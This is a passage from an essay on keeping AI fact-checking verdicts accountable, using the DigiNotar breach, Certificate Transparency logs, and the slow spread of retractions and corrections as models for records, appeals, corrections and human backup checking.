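| Later changes | None |

A parent who knows that the failed sample came from the school can see from the quotation that the report is about a different place. The libraries can use the version numbers to find other verdicts from the same set-up. The confidence figure is useful only if someone tests it. About nine in ten verdicts published at 90% confidence should turn out to be right, and anyone can check this if there is a public record.

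Asking the service again later can't replace the record, because the model may have been retired. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report 22 model retirements at three companies, with a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. They also compared a retired model's answers on 50 approve-or-decline cases with those of the replacement its host recommended. The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%), nearly always from approval to refusal. The two models ran with different settings, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but nobody can assume a replacement would have reached the same verdict.

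When the researchers repeated identical requests to the same model, its decision rarely changed, but in 22% of cases for one family of models and 38% for another, it gave the same decision with differently worded reasons. The service therefore has to save its reasons when it gives the verdict.

Some operators won't publish their instructions because people could tailor documents to them. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes running the model in a sealed area of a computer chip, which signs a record of the document, the model, the scoring rules and the output. An outside auditor can then confirm that the declared model processed the unaltered document. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker, and the signature doesn't show that the judgement was good.

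### How DigiNotar lost track of its own certificates

An operator may want to alter an old record to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, and an intruder may alter it without the operator's knowledge. The Dutch company DigiNotar suffered such an intrusion in 2011.

DigiNotar was a certificate authority. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate if an authority on its list has signed it. Any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any website, so a break-in at one of them put visitors to every website at risk.

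Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the attack, reconstructs it in *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when someone restored a routine test that had stopped working and it showed that the certificates issued did not match the company's office records. Staff cancelled the rogue certificates they could find and by the end of the month believed they had contained the break-in.

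They had missed a certificate for google.com. Attackers used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August, 49 days after the first rogue certificate, a Gmail user there posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates and had rejected this one.

Both discoveries came from comparing the certificates with a second source. DigiNotar's own logs were much less useful, because the company kept them on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't rule out more, because a log without suspicious entries might have been altered.

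### What a public log proves

The break-in led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs. The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the method in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The log's software computes a fingerprint, or short identifying code, for each entry. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair, repeating this until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that fingerprint.

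To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprints at each level, which anyone can use to recompute the top fingerprint. A log with seven entries needs at most three neighbours, and a log with a million needs about 20. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. If the operator rewrites an old verdict, the top fingerprint changes, and no valid proof can connect the new fingerprint to the one that outsiders saved.

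These proofs can't show that an entry is true. A log would preserve the wrong verdict about the water just as well as a correct one. A dishonest operator could also show different people different versions of the log, and they would discover this only by comparing top fingerprints. Each library could make this easy by posting the day's top fingerprint on its website.

Somebody also has to read the log. Laurie and colleagues expect website owners to look for certificates they didn't request, but even experts can fail to do this. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that a Croatian authority, Fina, issued for one of Cloudflare's own internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in the public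 logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and sells alerts based on these logs, yet it learned about the certificates from outsiders in September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates for internet addresses, and it produced so many routine alerts that the company had not turned it on for all its domains.

Laurie and colleagues note that the same method can log any data, so it would work for verdicts. The water company and the mayor would have good reason to watch for verdicts about themselves. But nobody in particular has a reason to watch a verdict about whether a vitamin prevents colds, so the libraries would have to assign someone to read a sample of these. An operator could also leave awkward verdicts out of the log, so there would need to be a counterpart to the browsers' rule. For example, websites that reuse verdicts could refuse any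 that lack a receipt. Answers to private questions should stay out of a public log, since the questions can reveal a person's illness or politics.

### Appeal, review and notice

The parent from the school reads the record and appeals. Anyone should be able to appeal, because if only the parties named in a verdict could, the libraries would hear from the water company but not from the people who drink the water. The appeal has to identify a specific error, in this case the sampling point. A librarian confirms within a day that the appeal identifies one and marks the verdict "under review". Without that check, a company could keep every unfavourable verdict under review by appealing constantly.

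Someone outside the original process, here a librarian in another county, then decides the appeal. The librarian examines the evidence before seeing the original reasoning and does not use the same AI service. Bicakci gives this role to an independent appeals board, which receives the signed record, so it doesn't have to take the agency's word for what the model read. The librarian calls the laboratory, gets the report on the school's tap and changes the verdict to "supported".

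The libraries keep the old entry in the log and link it to the new verdict, which they add with the date and the reason for the change. They also search the log for other verdicts that relied on the same report, because the mistake may have affected those too. They then notify everyone who received or reused the verdict. To do this, they need a list of the websites that reused it and a way for readers to sign up for corrections without the libraries storing everyone's questions.

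### How slowly corrections travel

Scientific journals have long experience with this last step. A journal that discovers serious error or fraud in a paper can retract it and publish a notice warning readers not to rely on it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

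*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of the retracted articles with any citations received more after retraction than before. This may be partly because some journals retracted articles before they could collect many citations. Retraction does reduce citations in some cases, and *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites evidence that the reduction is larger for highly cited papers.

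Delay is one cause of the problem. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals published notices about them an average of five years after publication, and citations normally peaked after about four to five years. Most notices therefore came too late to affect much of the papers' use, and the study found little sign that they had any effect. Jodi Schneider doubts that results from one researcher's papers apply generally.

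Emailing researchers who have cited retracted articles has not stopped new citations of those articles. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned about 16,000 retracted articles to two groups and sent 246,749 emails to researchers who had cited articles in one group. Of the researchers who answered a survey question, 80.6% said they had not known about any of the retractions. A year later, the articles in that group were still receiving new citations at about the same rate as the others. One likely reason is that many new citations came from people who had never cited the article and so received no email.

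*Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, tested whether emailing authors leads to corrections. The researchers emailed authors about 86 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. Removing those trials would probably have changed the findings in about half of the publications they had identified. After a year, only nine publications had corrections. Emailing three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections. The researchers recommend marking affected publications until their authors resolve the problem.

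AI systems can also miss corrections. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a public dataset for training legal models against official corrections to EU laws. Of the 2,082 corrected errors that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) remained uncorrected in the dataset. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. When labels gave each version's date and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time.

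That test was easy because the label made the answer almost obvious, and an AI model did nearly all the classification in the study. Still, it suggests that, as a simple precaution, the libraries should put the correction and its date in the text of the old verdict, where any AI that finds the page will read it. Publishers do something similar for retractions. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) sets out how to create retraction data, pass it on and display it.

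### One wrong verdict on fifty sites

The email trial had nine corrections among 86 publications, or about 10%. If the fifty websites that copied the verdict about the water responded similarly, emails might lead roughly five of them to correct it within a year. Two of the 88 publications that Avenell and colleagues first identified had corrections before any emails went out, which suggests that about one site in fifty would correct the verdict without being notified.

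Corrections can also reach websites automatically. If a site fetches the verdict from the libraries' record each time someone opens the page, a correction appears there at once. Suppose forty of the fifty sites do this, while the other ten pasted in the text and are notified of the correction by email.

| | Sites with the wrong verdict after a day | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50 | 49 |
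| Email to all 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Automatic update on 40, email to 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 200 readers a day per page, the wrong verdict gets about 70,000 views in the week after the correction if the libraries rely on emails, and about 14,000 with automatic updates. Emails might do better than they did in the trial, because a webpage is easier to change than a medical guideline. The result also depends heavily on how many sites fetch the verdict. If only ten did, about 36 sites would still have the wrong verdict after a year.

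Neither method reaches people who copied the verdict from one of the fifty. Hsiao and Schneider cite a case study which found that 23 of 161 second-generation citations of one retracted paper relied on its information without citing it directly.

Automatic updates would spread a mistaken or malicious correction to forty sites just as quickly, so each site should show the earlier verdict beside the new one. The libraries could require two people to approve any correction before the sites receive it.

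### Suspending verdicts and switching to another source

Sometimes an operator knows that something has gone wrong but not which verdicts it affected. DigiNotar's intruder could have made certificates that looked identical to genuine ones, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. But notaries, lawyers and ministries depended on the certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that the collapse disrupted online government services. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, but most of its remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November, 59 days after the government's announcement.

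A verification service can avoid such a scramble by deciding in advance when it will suspend verdicts on a topic. The libraries might do so after an unapproved change to the instructions, after two successful appeals with the same cause in a week, or after a bad result on questions with known answers. For example, if the service is normally wrong on 4% of questions, five or more errors in a batch of 20 water questions would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand batches. Suspending one topic leaves the rest of the service running. The service should tell readers that verdicts are suspended and why, and show them the evidence collected so far, because many would turn to another chatbot if they saw a blank page.

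The backup should not share the suspended service's model or search index. In practice it will often be people, who are slower. On the posts Wack and Warren studied, the median published Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post. Readers also can't use the notes to confirm that a post is accurate, because X's software never displays confirming notes. Contributors had written such notes on 1,557 of the posts.

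Human checkers also can't check as many claims as an AI service. If readers ask about 60 different health and water claims a day, and two librarians can each check eight, 44 claims will have no verdict. The librarians need a rule for choosing the 16, such as starting with claims that could lead someone to drink unsafe water or stop taking a medicine.

The libraries should rehearse the switch, perhaps by suspending a topic for a day twice a year without warning the staff. They could record how long the notice took to appear, how many of the fifty sites displayed it, and how many claims people checked correctly. A rehearsal can reveal safeguards that have stopped working, as DigiNotar's routine test did. Before the service resumes after a real suspension, the libraries should know the cause, repeat the known-answer questions and recheck the verdicts from the affected period.

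### Whether people will still be able to check

People can serve as a backup only if enough of them keep practising. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also saw a large drop in proposed notes but cautioned that their paper "does not provide evidence of a causal effect". They suspect that people use AI checks instead of Community Notes.

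Community Notes had other problems. Indicator reports that 63% of the writers who joined in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. This probably discouraged some volunteers, since people whose first note narrowly qualified for publication were about 5% more likely to write another than those whose first note narrowly missed. A projection from only three months of data can't easily separate Grok's effect from a decline already under way. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) says only that Grok and AI note writers may affect participation.

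Evidence from other communities is mixed. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost about a quarter of its activity after ChatGPT's launch, according to research cited in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). But that paper's own data rule out a fall of more than 3.4% in information-seeking posts on Reddit. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes AI as speeding up a decline that also had other causes.

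People might also keep checking but get worse at it. The experiments by DeVerna, Renault and their colleagues don't answer this question, because they measured how people responded to an AI's answer, not how well people judge without one. To find out whether AI weakens judgement, researchers would have to let one group use it for some months, then take it away and compare the group's judgement with that of people who never had it.

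Thwaites and Watkins, in *The Future of Fact-Checking*, discuss a philosophical version of the worry, which they trace to John Stuart Mill. They imagine Naomi, who believes a vaccine is safe only because an automated checker did not flag a post that said so. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know the reasons for it, so she may abandon it when a protester tells her the vaccine is poisonous. If a checker caught nearly every falsehood, many people would hold their beliefs this way.

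Thwaites and Watkins reply that this complacency depends on how developers design the checker. They recommend that it cover only high-stakes subjects, so that readers can't assume an unflagged post is true, and that it show the evidence behind every flag. Their argument is about tools that flag posts automatically. People who ask a chatbot about a post have already begun to doubt it, so they are using some judgement of their own.

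Both remedies depend on what readers do. Some will assume that an unflagged post has passed a check, whatever the service says about its coverage. Evidence helps only readers who look at it, and many chatbot users rarely do. Automated checking need not make people complacent, but designers would have to test whether a particular service does.

The libraries can protect their staff's skills more directly by having them check some claims without AI. If one person in each of the twenty libraries checked two claims a week, they would complete about 2,000 a year. The work would keep twenty people in practice and supply new known-answer questions for testing the service. If their accuracy fell from one year to the next on claims of similar difficulty, the libraries would know that their backup was getting weaker before they had to rely on it.
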